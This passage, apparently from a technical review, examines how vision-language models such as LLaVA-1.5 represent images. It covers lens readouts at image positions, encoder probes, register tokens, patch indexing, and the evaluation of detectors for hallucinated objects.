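| Task | Chance | CLIP, direct | CLIP, full model | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Semantic matching | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
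| Affordance matching | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Nearer object (depth) | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Odd object out | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

The full model did worse than its vision encoder alone every time, often scoring near chance. Averaged over the four encoders, the loss was 45.5 points for low-level matching. Fu and colleagues describe the 21.7-point loss for depth as the smallest, but their numbers give a loss of about 15 points for semantic matching. Even the depth scores may depend little on the image, since the model with CLIP still scored 61.8% when given a blank picture, half a point less than with the real one. Some scores are well below chance, which suggests that the models sometimes gave no valid option.

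DINOv2 was the best encoder in five of the six direct tests, but it was not part of the best full model in any of them. Ranking encoders by the full models' answers would therefore give the wrong order.

Fu and colleagues also ran the direct tests on the image states after the connector and after each decoder layer. Accuracy mostly held up in the four tasks they tested this way. The main exception was DINOv2, whose accuracy on affordance and art style fell sharply in the decoder's last layer. The information therefore reaches the decoder and stays in its image states through most of its layers.

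A lens would still not show the answer to a matching question, and better reference vectors would not help much, because the answer depends on comparing two states and a lens decodes one at a time. It might correctly return "leg" at all four candidate points without showing which one is the left foreleg. The art-style matrix depends on even more states, since it sums over every patch. We should therefore expect the lens to return no word for this kind of information, even if the encoder, the connector and the lens all work well.

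The comparison isn't quite fair to the full models. The direct method is given the locations of the marked points and the comparison to make, while the model has to find the letters in the picture, interpret the question and then compare the points. Fu and colleagues added 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors to the prompt and fitted them on 1,000 examples. This improved performance only slightly, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. Some of the gap will still come from the model's harder task, in addition to any failure to use the features.

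Other tests have found the same gap. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear classifiers on the encoder's features solve simple tasks about shapes with over 99% accuracy, while the full models do poorly. In *Sophon* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, open models without special training scored 35 to 55%, even though classifiers could recover the spatial content from their encoders. Fine-tuning could correct the answers, but it changed the classifiers' results on the encoder by no more than a few points, so the correction must have happened outside the encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' answers with the results of classifiers on the encoder, the connector and the decoder's output. This comparison can show where a loss occurs, which a list of decoded words can't do.

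### Where image states come to match the decoder's features

If the encoder's output is fixed before the decoder begins, and a word first becomes readable in a late layer, then the layers in between made it readable. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for where this happens. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, with a single linear layer and trained only that layer.

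Instead of a lens, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a state by adding up a few directions from a long list:

SAE_l(h) = c + Σ_k z_k d_k, with most of the z_k equal to zero.

Each layer l has its own autoencoder, which other researchers had trained on text. Each direction d_k, or feature, comes with a short description of the kind of text that activates it. For the visual tokens at each layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured the average squared error,

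E_l = (1/N) Σ_i |h_i^l − SAE_l(h_i^l)|²,

and the share of features that were active. They also took the three most active features in each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of the descriptions strongly matched something in it. They left out features that were active on more than 5% of the images, which works as a crude control for descriptions that fit everything.

All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image states are fully mapped onto the language model's features at that layer and misaligned in earlier ones. They point out that the logit lens could not have shown this because it suits only the later layers.

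This seems to contradict Krojer and colleagues, who found readable tokens from the input onwards. The Mid-Layer Leap, in which early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text, could explain the difference. The autoencoder for layer 1 was trained only on text states from layer 1, so it fits such tokens poorly, whereas LatentLens searches all its stored layers. Applying a middle layer's autoencoder to visual tokens from an early layer would test this explanation.

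The set-up also calls for some caution. Squared error grows with the square of the state vector's length, so at the same relative accuracy, a vector ten times as long has an error a hundred times as large. Krojer and colleagues found very long visual tokens in their own models, and if Gemma's are long too, the early errors partly reflect scale. The matching descriptions don't depend on length in this way and are more convincing evidence. The autoencoders also come from the base version of Gemma, while the experiment used the instruction-tuned version, though a comparison on text alone partly controls for this. The model is also rather weak. It correctly answered 72.6% of yes/no questions about whether objects were present, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so layer 18 may not be typical of models with a trained decoder. However, *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar trend in LLaVA-NeXT,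 whose representations become more multimodal from layer to layer.

*Line of Sight* also shows directly that decoder states can hold content the encoder never supplied. The researchers took a picture of a cannon on dry land and activated a water-related feature at every image position. The model then described a water-filled moat. A readout of the edited states would presumably have found water too, even though the encoder's output came from a picture of dry land.

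### Number words in the background

No one edits the states in ordinary use, so a word that the decoder adds by itself would be more informative. The best candidate is the number words that Neo and colleagues decoded in the background of a photograph of apples. These words still appeared when the researchers replaced the vectors at those positions with an average over 50,000 other images. But the vectors at the other positions, including those on the apples, were still in place, so the decoder could have derived the number from information the encoder supplied there.

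Alternatively, the decoder may produce number words at featureless positions whatever the picture shows. Two further tests would help decide whether this is so. One is to replace the vectors at all 576 positions, since any number that still appears does not depend on this image. The other is to use a similar photograph with more apples and see whether the number changes.

Another test uses the decoder's causal mask. LLaVA-1.5 orders the patches row by row from the top, so a background position above the highest apple comes before all the apple positions and can't receive information from them. If a correct number appears there, the encoder must already have spread information about the apples to earlier patches.

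Neo and colleagues wonder whether such additions by the decoder explain why models built on CLIP often classify images worse than CLIP does alone. A single photograph is too little evidence to establish this.

### Information has to come from somewhere

There is a good argument on the other side. If the image comes first and the text before it is always the same, the decoder has no source of information about this particular picture except the encoder's vectors. In symbols, for any property Y of the image,

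I(Y; h_i^l) ≤ I(Y; v_1, …, v_i),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. No amount of processing can raise it. If a lens returns "dog" at some position far more often for pictures with dogs than for pictures without them, the encoder's output must distinguish the two kinds of picture. This holds for every lens and every layer, and it does not depend on how the connector was trained.

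So a readout can establish a minimum for what the encoder supplies, and the ablations are consistent with this. The caption-trained connector shows that CLIP separates many kinds of things, and the failure of the top-or-bottom connector does not contradict that.

However, this argument concerns rates over many images, so a correct word for a single picture could still be a guess. The evidence may also be indirect. If the encoder conveys only a tennis court, the decoder may well produce "racket", and will often be right, because rackets and courts tend to appear together. The word is then informative about rackets even though the encoder has not registered one. The inequality also involves all the vectors up to position i, so it doesn't show that v_i had the information. If a question precedes the image, even the minimal conclusion fails, because "dog" may come from the question.

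The inequality also doesn't limit how easy the information is to read. One model that Fu and colleagues tested had an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its image states supported better judgements of art style in late decoder layers than in early ones. The decoder can't have added any information about the paintings, so it must have rearranged what it had into a form that suited the test, as in the example with the socks. Information can therefore become easier to read across layers while the amount of it stays constant or even falls.

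### Encoder features that enter at several layers

So far the encoder's output has entered the decoder once, at layer 0. In Qwen3-VL it enters four times, because the first three decoder layers also receive features from intermediate layers of the encoder, a design that the Qwen Team calls DeepStack. The residual sum for those layers becomes

h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l + s_i^l, for l = 1, 2, 3,

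where s_i^l is the added encoder feature after it has passed through a connector of its own.

This changes how to interpret a layer-by-layer readout. In LLaVA, if "stripes" is absent at layer 0 and present at layer 2, the decoder's first two layers must have made it readable. In Qwen3-VL, it may have come from s_i^1 or s_i^2 instead. The layer-0 readout also no longer covers everything the encoder supplies, so a word's absence there is even weaker evidence than usual that the encoder did not supply it. Intermediate encoder layers may well carry finer visual detail than the last one. If so, words for colours and textures would probably be the most affected.

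Ablations need the same correction. Replacing p_i with an average vector leaves three other encoder vectors at the same position, so an experiment like the one with the apples could attribute a surviving word to the decoder only if it replaced all four. To separate the two sources, a researcher could run the model with the added features taken from a different image and see which words change. From layer 4 onwards no new features arrive, so changes between layers again come from the decoder alone. The inequality still holds if one adds all the s vectors up to position i to its right-hand side.

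### Reading the encoder directly

Researchers can study what the encoder represents without the decoder. Because the encoder has no vocabulary, each method needs labels, words or pictures from another source and relies on an assumption about them.

The simplest method is to train a probe on the encoder's vectors, with labels the researcher supplies. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used linear probes to test whether the encoders of four models represent the slant and curvature of textured surfaces. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the vectors entering the encoder's first layer contained almost none of this information. The probes explained at most 3% of the variance in any geometric quantity, and their accuracy on curvature was near chance at 56.5%. For LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the four reported probe scores ranged from 0.905 to 0.997. The encoder must therefore compute the geometry in its own layers, and the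 researchers attribute the full models' failure to the interface with language.

A probe can detect only the properties its trainer chose to label. A linear probe also assumes that the property lies along a direction, so it would miss properties encoded in other ways. A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the encoder's output. The probes in *Anchored, Not Graded* used the average over all positions, which assumes that location doesn't matter.

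Sparse autoencoders need no labels in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trains them on CLIP's own vectors and checks against a large user study whether each feature responds to a single concept. Changing such features inside CLIP's encoder changed what LLaVA wrote, without any change to the language model. This connects an encoder feature to the text without decoding words at image positions. But someone still has to look at the images that activate a feature to decide what it stands for.

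CLIP offers a further possibility, because its developers trained it together with a text network. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt write the vector that CLIP produces for a whole image as a sum,

z = Σ_(l,h,i) c_(l,h,i) + other terms,

where c_(l,h,i) is what attention head h in layer l contributes from patch i. Each contribution lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so one can compare it directly with the vectors of written descriptions. Some heads turn out to specialise, for instance in shapes or in locations. The method assumes that a contribution means by itself what its nearest descriptions mean, and it ignores effects that pass through later layers. It also describes the summary vector for the image. LLaVA's decoder doesn't receive that vector, only the ones for the patches, and Venhoff and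 colleagues left it out of their model too.

The Diffusion Steering Lens feeds the contributions of parts of a vision transformer to an image generator, so the researcher sees a picture instead of words. A picture can convey a texture or a pose that no single word covers. The researcher has to assume that the generator draws what the vector contains, but a generator trained on photographs will also add whatever usually goes with it, which is the same problem that generated descriptions have.

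A small experiment in 2026 also tried to apply the Jacobian lens to the encoder rather than a decoder, by fitting one to the layers of CLIP. It worked only after averaging over the patches, which discards information about where things are in the picture, and after calibrating each word's score separately, presumably because some words otherwise scored high on every image. The lens then chose among 45 words. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time, so a good result would mean something, but the lens has to assign one of those words to every picture, including a picture that shows none of the 45 things.

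## Whether an image position stands for its patch

Papers on visual tokens often print each decoded word over the patch at the same position in the grid. This layout assumes that the position's index maps to the right pixels and that the vector there mostly describes those pixels. The first assumption can be checked with arithmetic, but the second needs experiments because the encoder and decoder both mix information from different patches.

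### From a pixel to an index

LLaVA-1.5 orders its patches row by row from the top left. With patches of 14 pixels and 24 patches per row, the pixel (x, y) belongs to

column = ⌊x / 14⌋, row = ⌊y / 14⌋, index = 24 × row + column,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and all counts start at zero. The pixel (200, 100) falls in column 14 and row 7, which gives index 24 × 7 + 14 = 182. The index counts from the first image position. If 35 text tokens come before the image, the same patch is at position 217 in the decoder's sequence.

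If the connector merges each two-by-two block of patches, as in Qwen2-VL, a 336-pixel image gives a 12-by-12 grid of visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Counting from zero, the pixel (200, 100) falls in column 7 of row 3, so its token has index 12 × 3 + 7 = 43. Someone who forgot the merging would look for that token's patch in column 19 of row 1, near the upper right corner.

The encoder also rarely receives the original photograph. Neo and colleagues describe LLaVA as first cropping the image to a square and then resizing it. Krojer and colleagues padded images for CLIP and squashed them into a square for SigLIP and DINOv2. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, the pixel (510, 50) ends up at a different index under each of these three methods.

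| Preparation | Place in the 336-pixel image | Column, row | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the sides, then shrink | (301, 35) | 21, 2 | 69 |
| Pad above and below, then shrink | (268, 68) | 19, 4 | 115 |
| Squash | (268, 35) | 19, 2 | 67 |

Cropping also discards 80 pixels on each side, so an object there has no index. Padding keeps the whole photograph, but 144 of the 576 positions contain only padding.

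Objects don't follow the grid either. A square object 28 pixels wide covers exactly four patches if it lines up with them. If it is shifted by 7 pixels in both directions, it touches nine patches and fills 44% of their combined area, and only one patch lies wholly inside it. The share of "object positions" that decode to the right name therefore depends partly on which boundary patches are counted as part of the object.

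Some models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately and add a shrunken overview of the whole picture. For example, an image of 672 by 672 pixels might become an overview followed by four tiles of 336 by 336. The pixel (400, 100) then has index 86 in the overview and index 172 in the second tile, which is index 1,324 in the full image sequence. The vectors at these two positions can decode to different words. The tile's vector contains finer detail, but the encoder computed it without the rest of the picture. If the model also inserts a separator after each row, every later index shifts.

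### Connectors without a grid

Not every connector keeps a grid. The Q-Former in BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, and the Perceiver resampler in Flamingo start from a small set of learned vectors called queries (32 in BLIP-2, 64 in Flamingo). Each query collects information from the whole image by attention. In a simplified single step, the output for query k is

o_k = Σ_i α_ki W v_i, with Σ_i α_ki = 1,

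where W is a learned matrix and the weight α_ki depends on how well the query matches the encoder's vector for patch i. The sum runs over all patches, and the weights differ from image to image. Query 5 may draw mainly on a face in one picture and on the sky in the next, so its index gives no location.

For a particular picture, a plot of the weights α_ki shows only part of where a query collected its information, because both modules repeat the step several times and the queries exchange information along the way.

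InstructBLIP also has a Q-Former. Wei and colleagues could still compute its caption recall, because recall ignores location, but counting correct words at the object's positions would have made no sense. Krojer and colleagues tested neither kind of connector and warn that readability may differ with those connectors.

Pooling, as in Gemma 3, is a milder case. Each visual token stands for a block of 16 patches, so it still has a location, but a decoded word can't be assigned to any one of those patches.

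### What the encoder and the decoder mix in

Even in LLaVA-1.5, the correct index identifies only the patch a vector started from, because the encoder's attention lets any patch affect any of the 576 output vectors.

The decoder then adds more context, but its causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Among the other image positions, position 182 can attend only to those in the seven rows above it and the 14 to its left. In a picture of a standing dog, positions on the legs can attend to those on the head, but not the reverse. If "dog" becomes readable at the legs in a late layer, that information may have come from the head.

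This asymmetry is absent in Gemma 3 and in PaliGemma, an earlier open model from Google, because each image position can attend to all the others. In PaliGemma, image positions can also attend to the prompt. In both models, a word decoded at the top left position could reflect content from anywhere in the image.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that visual tokens stop representing their patches because the decoder mixes them with text, and they propose Logit Lens Loss as a remedy. But they put the image before the question and answer under a causal mask, so the visual tokens can't attend to either. Any such loss must come from other image positions, text before the image, or the decoder's feed-forward layers.

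In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed the decoder's share of the mixing by stopping all positions from attending to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They passed these tokens through every layer and then decoded them. Any word about the image decoded at a position must then come from the connector's vector at that position. If "dog" appears at the legs in an ordinary run but not in this one, the decoder's attention probably brought it there.

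A visual token can hold a good deal of information about its own patch. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) made images in which an object or a piece of text fitted into a single patch. One visual token often contained the object's identity, colour and shape before the decoder processed it. They also report that further decoder processing could make the model's answers about colour depend too much on the background.

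### Replacing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested where object information is located when it enters the decoder. They replaced selected visual tokens with an average vector and checked whether the model still identified the object. They asked the model to describe the image, to answer "Is there a …?", or to answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of initially correct identifications that LLaVA-1.5 lost after the replacement.

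| Replaced tokens (average number) | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and tokens up to two away (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient scores (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The gradient baseline uses integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to the score of "Yes" by adding up derivatives over 50 steps. This baseline is strong because it chooses tokens for their effect on the answer, yet replacing 40 of them did less damage than replacing the roughly 33 tokens that cover the object and its immediate surroundings. The two sets may overlap a good deal, so this test doesn't compare object tokens with background tokens. The random baseline comes close to that comparison.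 Replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect, so the average vector itself isn't what disrupts the model.

Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 images. Each contained a single instance of the target object and fewer than four annotated objects, and the target covered 1,000 to 2,000 pixels. They also hid the target behind noise and kept an image only if the model then failed to identify it. This removed cases where the model could guess the target from the rest of the image, such as a baseball bat from the players.

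However, the LLaVA-1.5 results seem to come from far fewer images. Every percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows, which suggests about 40 images. The 71.8% would then be 28 of 39 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56 to 83%. That is still far from the random baseline, but the lead over the gradient baseline is only nine images.

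The results for LLaVA-Phi, a smaller model, are more reliable. Its yes/no percentages are consistent with a sample of 488 images. Replacing the object tokens and those adjacent to them removed 86.5% of correct answers, compared with 26.6% for 40 tokens selected by gradient and none for 40 random tokens.

Neo and colleagues conclude that object information is highly localised, but their results suggest that some of it lies outside the object's own tokens. They kept only images on which the model failed when noise hid the object's pixels. When they instead replaced the object's tokens after the encoder had processed the image, two-thirds of the mentions of the object in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions survived. Much of the surviving information was presumably in the neighbouring tokens, since replacing those as well removed more than half of the remaining mentions. The encoder may have spread it there,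 or some of the object's outline may have fallen into patches that the researchers did not count as part of it.

The evidence therefore supports a location accurate to within about one patch in each direction. The LatentLens test, which uses a box of nine patches, is no more precise, and 11 to 16% of the accepted interpretations still referred to something elsewhere in the image.

The experiment also provides little evidence about words decoded in later layers. Replacing a vector at the input removes its information from that position and from every later position that would have received it. By layer 25, "dog" may be decodable from the grass below the dog, and the same ablation would remove it there too. Locating the information at layer 25 would require replacing states at that layer. One could test whether a particular word came from its own position by replacing the input vector only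 there, as Neo and colleagues did for the number words in the photograph of apples.

### Background positions with very long vectors

At a few positions, the output vector has almost no connection to the content of the patch at that position. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large vision transformers produce some output vectors with about ten times the norm of the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of positions had one. These positions are mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resemble their neighbours.

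Linear probes recovered less local information from the long vectors. They identified the patch's exact position from 41.7% of ordinary vectors and 22.8% of long ones, and they reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from the long ones. Yet a single long vector was much better for classifying the whole picture. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with a long vector and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network detects patches that add little information and reuses their positions to store global information. When they trained networks with a few extra input vectors, called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the image positions. Others, including Neo and colleagues, call the long vectors themselves "register tokens".

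Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of what happens to a patch when a long vector forms on it, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone has written a different word on it. By editing a small set of neurons, they made the long vectors form on the patches with the writing. The writing then caused a misclassification in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%, about the same as when they blanked out the writing in the picture (7.6%).

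LLaVA-1.5 inherits such vectors from CLIP. Luo and colleagues found three to five per image with a length above 100, while most of the others were below 60. They decoded 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people with the decoder's attention to visual tokens switched off. The long vectors were strongly associated with "cat" or "person", and the others much less so. A lens may therefore return "cat" at a patch of blank wall even if the model has not misclassified that patch.

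Luo and colleagues also show attention maps in which positions all over the foreground or background attend to a long vector, while an ordinary vector gets attention mainly from its neighbours. These maps are weaker evidence about what the long vector contains, because that depends on which positions it attends to, not on which positions attend to it.

Fan and colleagues disagree that these vectors carry information about the image. They averaged the long vectors within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 from one image to the next. The nearest row of the embedding matrix was the fragment "igh". But a high cosine doesn't rule out differences that matter. If two vectors share a component of length 100 and each has a component of length 10 specific to its image, at right angles to everything else, their cosine is

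100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.990.

The embedding lens would return the same fragment for both, but a classifier or the decoder's later layers could still use the specific part, so both findings may be right.

Models seem to have little need for the contents of these vectors on standard tests. When Neo and colleagues replaced an average of 3.1 long vectors per image, LLaVA-1.5 lost 5.1% of its correct mentions in descriptions (probably two images) and none of its correct yes/no answers. Fan and colleagues removed the long vectors, and the model's average over a set of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. Jiang and colleagues moved the long activations in the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B to an extra token that the decoder never received. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the decoder's attention maps became cleaner.

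Neo and colleagues tested small objects, a case that does not favour global information. On 600 questions from several benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that the long vectors alone gave strong results on simple pictures, while removing them helped with questions about detail in crowded pictures. They also improved several models by moving these vectors to the front of the image sequence, where all later positions can attend to them. After this move, the formula for the index no longer holds.

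The decoder also has "visual sinks" of its own, image positions that attract a great deal of attention whatever the input. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that masking these sinks hardly changed performance, while masking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. According to Luo and colleagues, these sinks stand out in different coordinates from the vectors inherited from CLIP, so a test for one kind can miss the other.

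*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) offers another account, in which long vectors mainly carry background structure and texture, and trained registers carry higher-level content. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders and had Gemma 3 caption the patches where each feature was most active. This labelling assumes that a vector describes its own patch, which is the point in dispute. Long vectors occur mostly on plain background, so the captions would mention background and texture even if the vectors described the whole scene. However, the researchers got a similar result after projecting the vectors into CLIP's space, so bias in Gemma's captions is less likely to be the whole explanation.

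*YARD* (2026) uses the loss of location in register tokens to reduce hallucinations. It gives the model these tokens as a degraded version of the image, because they keep the general content but have no stable link to particular patches. It then contrasts the model's predictions from the degraded and normal versions.

The problem may affect many more than a handful of positions. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40% of visual tokens are nearly the same in every image. Besides the sinks, these include "dead" tokens, which receive little attention and whose nearest vocabulary entries are punctuation or parts of words. The exact share is doubtful because they also describe the dead cluster as larger than all the others combined, which would put it above 50% on its own. If the estimate is roughly right, many of the words in any map of decoded words are at the correct coordinates but give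 no information about the patches there.

### Heatmaps as coarse segmentation

Instead of listing the top word at each position, one can choose a word and plot its probability over the grid. Neo and colleagues suggest that such maps could outline objects at almost no extra cost. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki measured this. For an unmodified model, the usual recipe takes the highest probability over all layers,

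m_i = max_l p(word | h_i^l),

and marks every position where m_i exceeds a threshold. They scored the resulting outlines by cIoU, which usually means the total overlap between predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area that either of them covers. The unmodified models scored around 60% on RefCOCO. On two related datasets, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 49% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 53%. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that the lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, but by this measure it did better there than on LLaVA.

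The grid limits these scores even for a perfect lens. For the 28-pixel square shifted by 7 pixels, the best set of patches is the central one and the four beside it, with an overlap of 50%. A 140-pixel square with the same shift can reach at most 84%. Small objects are therefore poor candidates, especially if the connector merges patches.

The order of the input is another limit, because if the image precedes the phrase, the map for "woman" can't depend on which of two women the phrase describes. A perfect map would mark both, and if they are equally large, its overlap with the intended one is 50%. The pictures in these datasets often contain several objects of the same class, so it is unclear how the unmodified models score close to 60%, though perhaps the target is often the largest object of its class.

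A heatmap may be more useful for finding an object than for outlining it. After fine-tuning with Logit Lens Loss, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki drew a box around the marked region and passed it to SAM, a segmentation model that works on the pixels. On RefCOCO, this raised the score by 7.6 points to 75.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and by 8.9 points to 80.1% for Qwen2.5-VL. LISA-7B, a model built for segmentation, scores 74.1%. They don't report results for this step with the unmodified models, so we don't know how good a box an ordinary heatmap would give.

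For an ordinary model, a heatmap can reasonably serve as a rough outline of an object when the connector keeps the grid, the object spans many patches, and the picture contains no other object of the same class. The researcher also has to know the word in advance and set the threshold on other images. A heatmap for "dog" has a brightest patch even when the picture contains no dog, and a threshold chosen separately for each picture would outline that patch.

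## When a word appears without the object, or an object without its word

A heatmap needs a threshold before it can outline a dog, and so does any claim that a word is "there". Let s(w, x) be the score that a readout gives word w for picture x, for example its probability at the best position. The readout reports the word if the score reaches a threshold τ. A false positive is a reported word whose object isn't in the picture. A false negative is an object in the picture whose word the readout doesn't report. The rates are

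false-positive rate = absent objects reported / all absent objects tested,

false-negative rate = present objects missed / all present objects tested.

Raising τ lowers the first rate and raises the second. Many papers avoid choosing τ by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen present object scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. We can't work out from the AUROC how many errors to expect at any particular threshold.

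That number also depends on how many absent objects the researcher tests. Suppose the false-positive rate is 5% and the false-negative rate is 20%. For a picture that contains 3 of COCO's 80 object classes, the readout reports on average 2.4 of those 3 and 3.9 of the 77 absent ones, so only 38% of the reported words are right. If the researcher tests only the objects in a caption, and three in four of those are in the picture, 98% of the reported words are right at the same error rates.

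Both definitions compare the word with the picture, not with the decoder's state. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) shows a model that mentioned a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat looked like one. If the image states resemble those for a handbag, a lens that returns "handbag" describes the states accurately even though there is no handbag in the picture.

### Where the errors come from

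Using a single threshold for all words can cause the readout to include absent objects and miss present ones, because some words score high on almost every picture. Suppose "person" typically reaches 0.15 in photographs without people, and "toaster" 0.001 in photographs without toasters. With a threshold of 0.1, the readout includes "person" for an empty street. It also misses a toaster when the word scores 0.05, although this is 50 times the word's usual value.

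Related concepts can raise the score of an absent object, because the decoder has learned from text which things occur together. Words in the prompt can do the same if they come before the image.

Tokenisation is a less obvious cause. A lens scores individual tokens, but many object names have several, so researchers need a rule for scoring the whole name. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, take the highest probability among the name's tokens, so a real dog gives "hot dog" a high score. They acknowledge that tokens shared between words add noise to their score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, use the first token, so "fire hydrant" gets the score of "fire" and may pass the threshold in a picture of a fireplace.

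The decoder may also represent an object with a different word from the one the researcher tests. Jiang and colleagues ranked the classes at each patch of LLaVA-1.5 and counted how often the correct one came in the top three. The correct class did so at 92% of 1,131 toilet patches, but at only 0.5% of 11,528 person patches. If the ranking covered only the 80 COCO classes, as their description suggests, a random order would give 3.75%, so the lens did worse than chance on people. They suspect that the decoder represents people with more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl". Counting these words as matches would reduce false negatives, but it would also make it more likely that one of them passes the threshold when no person is present.

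For rare objects, the problem may lie in the model rather than the word list. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows LLaVA calling a clearly visible bollard a "traffic light". This is an error in the model's answer, and the paper doesn't test a lens on it. If a lens failed to return "bollard" there, we would need further tests to tell whether the state lacked the concept or the tokenizer had split its name into fragments.

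### Internal confidence

Jiang and colleagues turned the logit lens into a detector for hallucinated objects, meaning objects that a model mentions although they aren't in the picture. Their score for an object o, which they call internal confidence, is

c_o = max_(l,i) p(o | h_i^l),

the highest probability that the lens gives the object's word at any image position i and any decoder layer l. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B caption 5,000 COCO photographs, then computed the score for each COCO object in the captions. As a baseline, they used the probability with which the model had generated the word.

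Internal confidence gave an AUROC of 83% for InstructBLIP and 68% for LLaVA, compared with 55% and 47% for the baseline. In a smaller test on 500 photographs, it gave 75% for LLaVA-NeXT and 83% for Cambrian-1, another open vision-language model, compared with baselines of 66% and 73%. The word for an object thus tends to be clearer in the image states when the object is real than when it is hallucinated, although the separation in LLaVA-1.5 is modest.

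Later measurements of the same score on LLaVA-1.5-7B differ quite a lot. Park and Li obtained 72.9% and Chen and colleagues 78.6%, perhaps because they used different photographs and different rules for matching words to objects. Their output-probability baselines scored 63.7% and 72.4%, much higher than the 47% above. This reduces the advantage of internal confidence from 21 points to 9 and 6, so part of the original gain evidently came from a weak baseline.

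The threshold also has to change with the model. When Jiang and colleagues used the score to choose which objects to remove from captions, they set the threshold at 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT. An object with a score of 0.25 would therefore be kept in a caption from LLaVA-1.5 but removed from one by LLaVA-NeXT.

### The maximum over positions and layers

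LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image positions and 32 decoder layers, so internal confidence is the largest of 18,432 probabilities. Suppose that an absent object's word passes the threshold at any one position and layer with probability q. If these events were independent, the chance that it passes somewhere among N of them would be

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table shows this chance for q = 1 in 100,000.

| Where the readout searches | N | Chance of a false positive |
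|---|---|---|
| One position in one layer | 1 | 0.001% |
| All positions in one layer | 576 | 0.6% |
| All positions in all layers | 18,432 | 16.8% |
| The same, with five synonyms | 92,160 | 60.2% |

Neighbouring patches often show the same thing, and a state changes only gradually from layer to layer, so in practice the events are not independent and the real increase is smaller. How much smaller depends on the model and the word. Even without independence, the false-positive rate is at most N × q and at least the rate at any single position and layer with the same threshold.

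One advantage of the maximum is that it finds many small objects that an average over the whole picture would miss. If a small object affects only two of 576 positions and its word has a probability of 0.9 at both, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is about 0.003.

A higher threshold can offset the extra chances of a false positive, but it has to be set by computing the same maximum on many photographs without the object and choosing τ so that 5% of them pass. This gives the desired rate even if the positions are not independent. The number of positions alone is a poor guide to the threshold. InstructBLIP passes only 32 image vectors to its decoder, yet Jiang and colleagues gave it a higher threshold than LLaVA-1.5.

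Park and Li show examples in which a single wrong region gives a hallucinated object high internal confidence, and they call the score overconfident. We would expect this from a maximum, but a few chosen pictures can't show how common the problem is.

### An absent object that the question names

Words from the prompt can also appear at image positions. The 2026 LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with the Jacobian lens. The experiment was small, with one author, one model, 39 photographs and 13 categories of object. The author asked the model whether an object, such as a lamp, was in the picture, and recorded how various words ranked among the 32,000 vocabulary tokens at the image positions.

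| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Median rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named | 430 | 3,142 |

(The post gives the two logit-lens figures for absent objects without labels, presumably in this order.)

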